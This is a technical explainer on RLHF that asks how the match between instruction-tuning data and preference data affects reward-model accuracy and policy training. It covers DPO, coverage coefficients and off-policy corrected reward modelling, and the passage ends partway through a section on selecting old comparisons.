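# How the match between instruction-tuning data and preference data affects RLHF

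## The training stages, the two datasets and what it means for them to match

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of several responses to a prompt is better. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. SFT uses instruction-tuning data, which pair each prompt with an answer worth imitating. RLHF uses preference data, which pair each prompt with two or more responses and a label marking which is better. When there are two responses, the better one is called "chosen" and the other "rejected".

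These two datasets need not resemble each other. A developer can run SFT on answers that contractors wrote and then download a preference dataset of responses from other companies' models. Common advice is to avoid this, on the view that preference training works better when the compared responses resemble what the model itself produces after SFT.

### One prompt through the pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many models' responses. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response reads "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other, longer response, which names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions can change and suggests checking a recent source.

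Suppose a developer wants a new model to handle this prompt well. For SFT, a contractor writes a good answer, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make that answer more probable. *DPO-Shift* (2025) gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the example answer, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ the instruction-tuning data and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to $y$. The model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses, is the "policy". It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product with one factor per token. The stage ends with the SFT model, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. Ask it the same question fifty times and it will return a range of answers, many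 of which no contractor wrote.

The next stage is labelling. In the standard account, the developer samples two answers from the SFT model and asks a person which is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they collected comparisons for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. They asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses at once, then turned each ranking into all its pairs, up to 36 for a single prompt.

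A reward model $r_\phi$ then learns to give each response a score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that one response beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to the score of every answer to the prompt changes none of these probabilities. With $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\mathcal{D}$ for the preference data, the reward model minimises

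$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

In the reinforcement learning stage the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

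Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, and the whole term is called the KL penalty. The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

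The two formulas average over different responses. The reward model learns from responses in $\mathcal{D}$, while the policy is rewarded for responses sampled from $\pi_\theta$. The formulas don't require these responses to be similar, and the question of match is how much they differ.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. The KL-penalised objective has a known solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put that into the Bradley–Terry model and the prompt term cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt, leaving a loss on the policy alone:

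$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y)$ is $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is positive when the policy gives a response more probability than the reference model does, and negative when the policy gives it less.

In this form of training the policy generates nothing. Its whole signal comes from responses that were already in the dataset.

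### On-policy, off-policy and matched data

On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data are responses from any other source. PPO uses on-policy responses throughout training. If a developer samples the responses for a preference dataset once, from the SFT model, they are on-policy for the first update and become gradually more off-policy as training changes the model.

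Writers disagree about what to call that last case. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, describes a looser usage in which "on-policy" covers anything from the current family of models. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) applies "off-policy" to responses that the model generated before training began, and "offline" to responses that came with the dataset. The same SFT-model samples are therefore on-policy under the first usage and off-policy under the second, so anyone comparing results across papers has to check where the responses came from.

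"Matched" is a looser condition, requiring that the prompts and responses in the preference data be distributed like the SFT model's prompts and outputs. Samples from the SFT model automatically meet the condition on responses, but samples from a closely related model might meet it nearly as well.

### What can match

The two datasets can match in their prompts but not their responses, or the reverse. InstructGPT, which later pipelines took as their template, had closely matched responses but rather badly matched prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of its 12,725 SFT training prompts (about 89%), while customers of OpenAI's API wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 reward-modelling prompts (about 80%) and all of the PPO prompts. The median SFT prompt was 283 tokens long, and the median reward-modelling prompt was 64. The responses matched closely because those in the preference data came from Ouyang and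 colleagues' own models.

Preference data can reuse the exact prompts from SFT or use new prompts of the same kind. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training models after pretraining, compared a preference set that used 100,000 prompts from the SFT training mix with one that used prompts from the same public sources that SFT had left out. The unused prompts gave slightly better results after DPO, and the best mixture combined both. These results suggest that prompt overlap between the two datasets should not be maximised, though they come from one recipe and the difference was small.

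The argument is mainly about responses. The instruction-tuning data affect preference training through the SFT model, since they do not appear in the reward loss, the KL-penalised objective or the DPO loss. The SFT model is both the starting point and the reference model for preference training, and in the standard account it also generates the responses. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) tests the effect of changing only the SFT model while keeping the preference data fixed (Safe-RLHF, which contains comparisons about helpfulness and safety). DPO reached a safety rate of 55.4% after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and 71.8% after SFT on safety data closer to the preference set. PPO's rate rose only from 99.5% to 99.6%, though a rate so close to 100% leaves little room to see an effect.

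Two datasets can therefore share every prompt and still not match. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) point out in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* that Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, another open model, both reuse SFT prompts in their preference data, but with responses from a variety of source models. Even reusing the SFT answers would not guarantee a match, because an SFT model imitates its data imperfectly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models on human summaries of Reddit posts, then asked people to compare the models' summaries with the human ones. People preferred the summaries from a supervised model ten times the size of their 1.3-billion-parameter model only 43% of the time.

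The last kind of match is between the model the reward model is built from and the model the policy starts from. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. Ouyang and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both started from their SFT models, but in principle any language model can be used. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports PPO runs with 17 different reward models, all starting from the Tulu 3 8B SFT model. That model averaged 54.1 on the evaluation tasks, and DPO on the Tulu preference data raised its average to 60.3. Reward models built from a different starting model, such as a Llama Instruct model, often failed to improve the policy, even when they scored at the top of the benchmark. A mismatch in training prompts also hurt, but less than a mismatch in starting model.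 Matched preference data would not fix this second problem, because it comes from the model being trained on that data.

Researchers have separately studied whether the instruction-tuning data fit the *pretrained* model, one stage earlier. Zhang and colleagues collect several responses to each instruction, pick the one to which the pretrained model gives the highest probability, and run SFT on that. On maths and coding tasks, training on these responses beat training on answers from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model they considered, by an average of 3.6 points for Mistral 7B and 2.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. Lambert writes that instruction data are not subject to the on-policy restriction, because SFT works directly on a base model and its loss involves no contrast between responses. These views are compatible, because a pretrained model may learn best from answers it didn't generate, and some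 of those answers may still suit it better than others. A good fit between the SFT data and the pretrained model doesn't ensure a match at the next stage, since the preference data can come from a different source.

### Measuring the match

The most direct measure of the match is the log-probability of the preference responses under the SFT model. To compute it, one runs each response through the model and adds up the logarithms of its token probabilities, then checks whether the total falls in the range the model gives its own samples. This takes one forward pass per response and doesn't require knowing who wrote it.

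A long response tends to have a lower total log-probability than a short one, even when each of its tokens is easier to predict, because every token multiplies the probability by another factor below one. If "Jacob Zuma" takes four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and the Ramaphosa answer takes forty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, the totals are about −2.8 and −8.9, so the longer answer looks much more foreign to the model. Dividing by length reverses the order, giving per-token averages of −0.69 and −0.22. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative per-token average, also corrects for length in this way. But later tokens in a long answer have more context behind them and are usually easier to predict, so the average can favor long responses instead. Comparing responses of similar length is safer than relying on the total or the average.

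There is a deeper problem with log-probability. A dataset that contained only the model's single likeliest answer to each prompt would score superbly and miss most of what the model produces. Density ratios catch this. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, treat the reward model's training data as the product of a prompt distribution $\rho_{\text{label}}(x)$ and a "behaviour policy", the source of the responses, which may be a mixture of several models. Writing $\mu(y\mid x)$ for that source and $\rho(x)$ for the prompts on which the policy will run, the ratio for any prompt and response is

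$$\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

At the start of preference training, $\pi_\theta$ is the SFT model. The first factor measures mismatch in the prompts, and the second measures mismatch in the responses. A ratio of 1 everywhere means a perfect match. A ratio of 20 means the policy produces a response 20 times as often as it appeared in the data collected for labelling, so the reward model had few examples of it to learn from. Tang and colleagues condense the ratios into a single number, the coverage coefficient, which bounds how much reward-model error can grow under the distribution shift.

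The second factor requires $\mu$, which nobody can compute for responses by human writers or by a commercial model that does not release its probabilities. In practice, people often use log-probability under the SFT model instead, which is the numerator without the denominator. Others control the source of the responses rather than measure the match. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a set of about 11,000 pairs in which a 7-billion-parameter SFT model generated both responses, so the response match holds by construction.

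Prompt overlap, the share of preference prompts that also occur in the instruction-tuning data, is the easiest measure to compute but, given the Tulu 3 result, probably the least informative.

### Where the argument comes from

The question hardly arose in the early systems, because the developers compared outputs of their own models. Stiennon and colleagues sampled summaries from the current policy, the initial supervised policy, the human-written references and various baselines. Their published label counts for the final reward model add up to roughly 64,700 comparisons. About 44% of these compared a human reference with a summary from one of their models, and the rest compared two of their models' summaries. This is matching in Lambert's soft sense. Only 1,051 labels compare two ordinary samples from the final 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, and far more involve its predecessors.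 Ouyang and colleagues likewise drew most of their comparisons from supervised policies and some from PPO policies.

Stiennon and colleagues make an early form of the argument in the same summarisation work, where they justify the KL penalty. One of its two purposes, they say, is to keep the policy from producing outputs too different from those in the reward model's training data. The penalty ties the policy to the SFT model, so it serves this purpose only if the reward model's training responses were close to the SFT model's outputs. DPO carries the same assumption. Rafailov and colleagues describe a pipeline in which both responses in each pair come from the reference model, and they recommend extra SFT on the chosen responses when the model that produced the data is unavailable.

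With public preference datasets, the responses being compared no longer come from the model being trained. In the PRISM example, Flan-T5-XXL wrote "Jacob Zuma" and GPT-4 wrote the longer answer. A developer who trains a new model on that pair teaches it to favour GPT-4's manner over Flan-T5's, even though the new model might never have answered in either way. Training on such data is now common. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), for example, runs DPO on the same two SFT models with each of five widely used public preference datasets, changing the preference data while keeping the starting models fixed.

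The argument for matching the datasets is that a reward model (or the implicit reward in DPO) is most accurate on responses like those in its training data. Preference training starts from the SFT model, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to it. Preference labels are therefore more useful on responses like the SFT model's than on other responses, because they improve accuracy on the kind of responses the policy will produce during training.

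This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Lambert, who accepts it, says that the need for on-policy preference data "is not well documented". He cites *RewardBench 2* as evidence, but its experiments changed the reward model's starting point or its whole training set. Swapping preference datasets changes both the prompts and the responses, so the resulting drop cannot show how much the source of the responses matters.

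Some evidence also seems to count against this argument. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the Tulu 3 8B SFT model trains with DPO on pairs of responses from two much smaller, weaker models outside the Tulu family. The chosen response comes from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The Tulu model's average over eleven benchmarks still rose from 57.2 to 63.4. This comparison doesn't show whether matched pairs would have done better or worse, but it does rule out the strong version of the argument, that mismatched comparisons would teach the model little or nothing.

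## How the source of the comparisons affects the accuracy of the reward model

Comparisons between other models' responses can improve a policy, as the DPO run on pairs from two small outside models showed. How much they reduce the reward model's accuracy is harder to determine, because accuracy varies with the type of response. A reward model may score short factual answers accurately but long cautious ones poorly, so the harm depends on which type the policy goes on to write.

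### From training error to error on the policy's responses

Tang and colleagues turn this dependence into an inequality. They assume a true reward $r^\star$ and a learned reward $r_\phi$, both between 0 and 1, and write $e(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - r^\star(x,y)$ for the error on one response. The value of a policy is the KL-penalised objective from the previous section. Anyone who could compute that value twice, once with each reward, would find the same KL penalty both times. The penalty cancels in the difference, which leaves the average error on the policy's own responses:

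$$J_\phi(\theta) - J^\star(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[e(x,y)\right]$$

The reward model's training data come from somewhere else, namely prompts from $\rho_{\text{label}}$ and responses from the source $\mu$. Call the density ratio from the previous section $w(x,y)$. It converts one average into the other by weighting the error on each response:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w\,e]$$

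Now comes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is never larger than the product of the two root mean squares:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w\,e]\right| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}$$

The factor with $e^2$ is the reward model's root mean squared error on its own training distribution. The factor with $w^2$ measures mismatch. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ between the policy's distribution and the training distribution is the training average of $(w-1)^2$. Since $w$ averages 1 over the training distribution, expanding the square gives $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2] = 1 + \chi^2$. Therefore

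$$\left|J_\phi(\theta) - J^\star(\theta)\right| \le \mathcal{C}(\theta)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}, \qquad \mathcal{C}(\theta) = \sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

$\mathcal{C}(\theta)$ is the coverage coefficient. It equals 1 when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. If the policy can generate a response that the source cannot, the ratio is infinite and the inequality gives no guarantee.

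This covers the value of one given policy, but a developer wants to find a good one. Suppose training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ that is best under the learned reward, while $\pi^\star$ is best under the true reward. The learned reward can rank $\hat\pi$ above $\pi^\star$ only by overrating $\hat\pi$ or underrating $\pi^\star$. The true reward lost by choosing $\hat\pi$ is at most the sum of these two errors, which is at most $(\mathcal{C}(\hat\pi) + \mathcal{C}(\pi^\star))$ times the root mean squared training error. So the comparisons need to cover both the policy that training finds and the better policy it might have missed.

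### Prompt mismatch and response mismatch

The density ratio $w$ is a prompt ratio $u(x)$ times a response ratio $v(x,y)$. Tang and colleagues show that the coefficient is likewise at most a prompt factor times a policy factor:

$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{label}}[u^2]}, \qquad \mathcal{C}_{\text{pol}}(\theta) = \max_x \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[v^2]}$$

The first average runs over the prompts in the preference data, and the second over the source's responses to one prompt $x$.

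The policy factor uses the value at the worst prompt, so a single prompt on which the policy has moved far from the data sets it for all prompts. The split is therefore looser than the original coefficient, but it separates two problems with different remedies. Choosing other prompts for labelling fixes the prompt factor, and sampling responses from another model fixes the policy factor.

InstructGPT's published prompt counts allow a rough estimate of the prompt factor. Customers wrote about 80% of the reward-modelling prompts and all of the PPO prompts. If the only distinction that matters is between customer and contractor prompts, the ratio is 1.25 for customer prompts and 0 for contractor prompts, which gives a factor of 1.12. If Ouyang and colleagues had instead collected their comparisons on the SFT prompts, of which customers wrote only 11%, the factor would have been about 3.0. The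 formula compares the preference prompts with the prompts on which the policy will run, not with the SFT prompts. Reusing SFT prompts in the preference data therefore helps only to the extent that they resemble the prompts of the reinforcement learning stage, which may be part of why Tulu 3 gained nothing from maximising prompt overlap.

Prompt shift can also make measured accuracy misleading. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares several ways of predicting which reward model will improve a policy most, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for the ground truth. Accuracy on the policy's training prompts was a much better predictor than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with the policy's gains. RewardBench 2 also supplies its own responses, so the difference in prompts may not fully explain this result.

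### An example with three responses

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in three ways, A, B and C, and after SFT it chooses them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. One developer collects matched data, in which the answers appear in those same proportions. Another downloads mismatched data, in which the proportions are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. A third mixes the two datasets equally and gets 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45. These numbers are invented, and the arithmetic does not come from Tang and colleagues. The comparison assumes that the reward model reaches the same training error on all three datasets.

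The squared coefficient is the sum, over the three answers, of the policy's probability squared divided by the data's probability. For the mismatched data at the start of training, that is

$$\frac{0.70^2}{0.10} + \frac{0.25^2}{0.05} + \frac{0.05^2}{0.85} = 4.90 + 1.25 + 0.003 = 6.15$$

and the square root is 2.48. The table repeats the calculation for two places to which training might take the policy.

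| Policy's probabilities for A, B, C | Matched data | Mismatched data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 (the SFT model) | 1.00 | 2.48 | 1.28 |
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 1.39 | 2.44 | 1.41 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 4.03 | 1.01 | 1.35 |

Matched data are the best of the three at the start, and much better than mismatched data. If training moves the policy moderately towards B, the matched set keeps most of its lead over the mismatched set, but the mixed set nearly catches up. If C is the best answer and training moves the policy there, the matched set becomes the worst of the three, because only one in twenty of its responses was a C. Data that match the starting policy may still contain few of the responses that the policy gives later in training.

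The mixed set never comes last, and this isn't a coincidence. An equal mixture contains every response at least half as often as either of its parts does, so its coefficient is at most $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, times the smaller of the two parts' coefficients. A developer who doesn't know where training will lead can therefore mix the two sets to avoid relying on the worse one, without giving up too much compared with the better one.

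An example shows how much error a coefficient of 4.03 can allow. Suppose a reward model trained on matched data overrates A and B by 0.05 each and C, which it rarely saw, by 0.40. Its root mean squared training error is only 0.10, and it overrates the SFT model's responses by less than 0.07 on average. But for the policy that produces C nine times in ten, the average error is 0.365, close to the limit of 0.41 that the inequality allows. The inequality is nearly exact here because the reward model's largest error is on the response that the policy now produces most often. Training tends to cause this, because it rewards the policy for producing overrated responses more often.

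How far the policy moves from the SFT model depends on the KL penalty. In the solution that DPO builds on, the best policy's density ratio against matched data is proportional to $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ for each prompt. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this to treat the accuracy of the optimised policy as a prediction problem on the reference model's responses, with exponentially more weight on those that score highly. If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the best policy stays near the SFT model at $\beta = 1$, and the coefficient for matched data is 1.06. The coefficient rises to 3.02 at $\beta = 0.2$ and 4.32 at $\beta = 0.1$. Matched data therefore give much less protection under a weak KL penalty.

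### How much weight the inequality can bear

The actual error can be far below this upper bound because overrating one response can offset underrating another. If a reward model overrates every response by 0.1, it overestimates every policy's value by 0.1, whatever the source of its data. This doesn't affect training because it doesn't change which policy looks best.

That same case shows why nobody can calculate the squared error from preference labels, which depend only on differences between rewards. Tang and colleagues call it an oracle quantity because computing it requires the true reward. Developers instead measure the share of held-out comparisons that the reward model gets right, usually using the same source as the training data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that write out a verdict on pairs of stories, warns that agreement with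 labels on a fixed set of stories doesn't establish that a reward model's preferences will be reliable on stories a policy writes later.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained language models as judges, each on responses from one of three models: a Llama 3 model, Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-1.7B, whose responses counted as on-policy. Every judge improved on held-out examples from its own source. However, the judges trained on off-policy responses did not improve results on the downstream tasks, whether those responses came from the weakest or the strongest of the three models. The paper suggests that these judges may have generalised poorly to other responses. The experiment isolates the effect of the response source better than the usual method of swapping one dataset for another, but it was done in mathematics, where quality is more clear-cut than in open conversation.

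The ratios can also be very large. The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, and *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this formula in its method for weighting training data. If the policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more probable than the source did, the ratio for the response is almost 14,000.

The coefficient $\mathcal{C}(\theta)$ grows too, because by a standard inequality it is at least the exponential of half the KL divergence between the policy's distribution and the training distribution. At a divergence of 20, it is at least 22,000. If the root mean squared training error is 0.1, the error bound exceeds 1 once the divergence passes 4.6. The bound is then uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1, which can't be off by more than 1 anyway.

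The formula counts every wording as a separate response. A reward model that has seen one polite refusal can probably score another with different wording, but the density ratio doesn't reflect their similarity. The three-answer example avoids this problem by grouping responses into kinds, which is roughly what a reward model does when it generalises. No one has a reliable way to group real text like this, so the coefficient is more useful for showing whether a change in the data raises or lowers the error than for predicting how large the error will be.

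### When more labels do not help

More labels reduce the training error. Whether the source of the comparisons still matters once there are enough labels depends on whether the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true preferences everywhere.

Suppose a reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per word, and people prefer longer summaries up to 60 words but shorter ones beyond that. The SFT model writes summaries of 20 to 60 words. On these samples, the reward model does best by adding points for every word, and it predicts the labels quite well. A policy trained on that reward starts to write 100-word summaries, a length at which the best setting would subtract points for every word. Another million labels on the SFT model's samples would make the estimate of points per word more precise, but the reward model would still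 add points where it should subtract them.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the general form of this argument. Let $\phi^\circ$ be the parameters that minimise the reward loss on the SFT model's samples, given unlimited labels. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters that minimise the same loss on samples from the current policy $\pi$. By definition,

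$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi^*)$$

The two sides are typically equal only at the first update, when the policy is still the SFT model. After that, ordinary reward modelling converges on $\phi^\circ$, but training the policy requires $\phi^*$. The policy gradients are then generally wrong too, and RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training. Ackermann and colleagues offer this as an explanation of overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving.

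This analysis starts from the favourable case, in which all the labelled responses come from the SFT model. If the labels compare other models' responses, the reward model's fitted parameters are already wrong at the first policy update. Matching the comparisons to the SFT model removes this initial error but not the error that arises later in training.

In the well-specified case some setting of the parameters is right everywhere, and things look very different. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) studies covariate shift, in which the inputs change between training and use while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. It proves, for a large set of such problems, that ordinary maximum likelihood on the original data is the best method up to a constant factor. The excess error on the new inputs falls in proportion to

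$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\left(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\right)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, $\mathcal{I}_S$ describes how much a training example reveals about each parameter, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ how much each parameter matters on the new inputs. The source still appears in the formula, but a poor source can be made up for with a larger $n$.

The three-answer example illustrates how the source affects the number of pairs that must be labelled. Suppose that a developer needs 1,000 comparisons of A with B, and draws both responses in each pair independently from one source, according to that source's proportions. The matched source compares A with B in 35% of pairs, so the developer has to label about 2,900 pairs. The mismatched source does so in only 1% of pairs, so the developer has to label 100,000. For 1,000 comparisons of C with either A or B, the mismatched source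 requires fewer pairs, about 3,900 compared with 10,500. Either source will eventually provide enough comparisons of any kind if it has full support, meaning that it gives every response some probability. Language models technically meet this condition, since they give no sequence of tokens a probability of exactly zero, but a response with a probability of $10^{-50}$ will in practice never be sampled for labelling.

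Ackermann and colleagues assume that reward models are generally misspecified, meaning that they cannot represent the human reward exactly. That seems right, if only because people disagree with one another and the Bradley–Terry model assigns each response a single score. But a reward model with billions of parameters can represent far more than a points-per-word rule, and on an ordinary labelling budget its errors on unfamiliar responses may come more from a shortage of examples than from misspecification. Fresh labels on the policy's current responses help whether or not the model is misspecified. Reweighting old labels can help with misspecification, but it adds no information about responses that the data barely contain, and if the model is well specified, it is less efficient than leaving the data unweighted.

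### Reweighting old comparisons

Off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose, aims at $\phi^*$ without new responses or labels. It trains the reward model on the old pairs again and gives each pair more weight if the current policy would be more likely to write it:

$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

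The label's probability cancels out of the weights because a person's preference between two given texts doesn't depend on which model wrote them. With these weights, the expected loss on the old pairs equals the expected loss on pairs from the current policy, so more data now lead towards $\phi^*$. The weights also increase variance. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the remaining error that grows in proportion to the largest weight $W$. Under that bound, offsetting a tenfold increase in $W$ takes a hundred times as many labels. In the three-answer example, about 25 of 10,000 matched pairs have C for both responses. For the policy that writes C nine times in ten, those 25 pairs carry 81% of the total weight.

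Exact correction would require a new reward model after every policy update, which would take far too much computation, so OCRM works in stages. Ackermann and colleagues train a reward model, run PPO on it for 100,000 samples, then compute the weights and retrain the reward model for the next stage. They also replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy, reasoning that the new reward model is accurate near that policy. Finally, they reset PPO's optimiser and its value function (the network that predicts expected reward).

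They first tried this on a toy problem with a single prompt, where a response is a point in a plane and the true reward is a bumpy surface. The reward model was a network with four hidden units, much too small to fit the surface. Under standard PPO, the true reward rose and then fell, as the reward model lost accuracy on the points the policy had moved to. Retraining the reward model with the full weights after every 200,000 samples restored its accuracy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. The toy problem is the cleanest support for the argument because the reward model is certain to be misspecified and the weights are exact.

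The language experiments used two tasks. The first was TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation task from Stiennon and colleagues' work, and the second was a version of AlpacaFarm, a set of chatbot instructions, cut to short prompts and answers. For each task, the SFT model generated 278,496 pairs. Skywork-Reward, a "gold" reward model with 8 billion parameters, labelled the pairs in place of humans and also evaluated the results. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which Skywork-Reward scored the trained model's answer higher than the dataset's reference answer.

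| Task and starting model | SFT | PPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

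The top row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations between 1.7 and 4.5 points, and every other row is a single run. The 6.9B runs used GRPO, a method similar to PPO but without a value function. OCRM beat PPO in all six settings, by at least 9 points on TL;DR with three stages and by about 3 points on AlpacaFarm. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the TL;DR rate for Pythia 1B was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with three-stage OCRM. Retraining the reward model takes little time compared with PPO, and the total running time rose from 549 to 653 minutes.

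The method works, at least on small models with synthetic labels, but it is less clear whether the weights are the reason. In a single-seed ablation on TL;DR, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised that to 67.5%. Full OCRM reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the two-stage gain therefore came from the new KL reference, and the remaining 1.1 points are smaller than the spread between seeds.

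The weights also stayed very close to 1. To control their variance, Ackermann and colleagues limit the ratio by mixing some of the current policy's probability into the denominator, then raise the result to the power 0.001. With those settings, no pair's weight can rise more than about half a percent above 1. Weights can fall further, but a pair has to become $e^{100}$ times less likely under the current policy before its weight drops to 0.9. Ackermann and colleagues compare the exponent to a geometric mean of the per-token ratios, but for AlpacaFarm answers of 106 tokens, a geometric mean would need an exponent nearer 0.01 for each response.

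Without the mixing, the win rates were 74.3% at an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, against 64.4% for PPO. The largest exponent produces far more uneven weights than the smallest, but the win rates show no trend. The experiments lack the natural control, an exponent of zero, which would retrain the reward model with equal weights. They are therefore much stronger evidence for the whole procedure than for the correction for distribution shift.

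OCRM also needs the probability that the source assigned to each response, which Ackermann and colleagues name as a limitation. In its current form, the method can't correct for the mismatch in public datasets of responses by human writers or closed commercial models, where the initial mismatch is likely to be worst.

Ackermann and colleagues tested a baseline that uses fresh responses without fresh human labels. It samples ten new answers per prompt from the current policy, groups them by meaning, and treats an answer from the largest group as preferred to an answer from another group. Retraining the reward model on these pairs gave worse results than plain PPO in three of four settings, including 57.1% against 62.9% on TL;DR with Pythia 1B. They had to reimplement this method from its description, so a better version may exist. Still, the result suggests that poorly labeled responses can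 do little to improve the reward model, even when they come from the current policy.

### Selecting old comparisons that resemble the policy

Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, use a cruder approach that needs no probabilities. They pause the policy's training and keep only the old preference pairs that resemble its current outputs. They call the task "inverse alignment" because it adjusts the reward model to suit a fixed policy.

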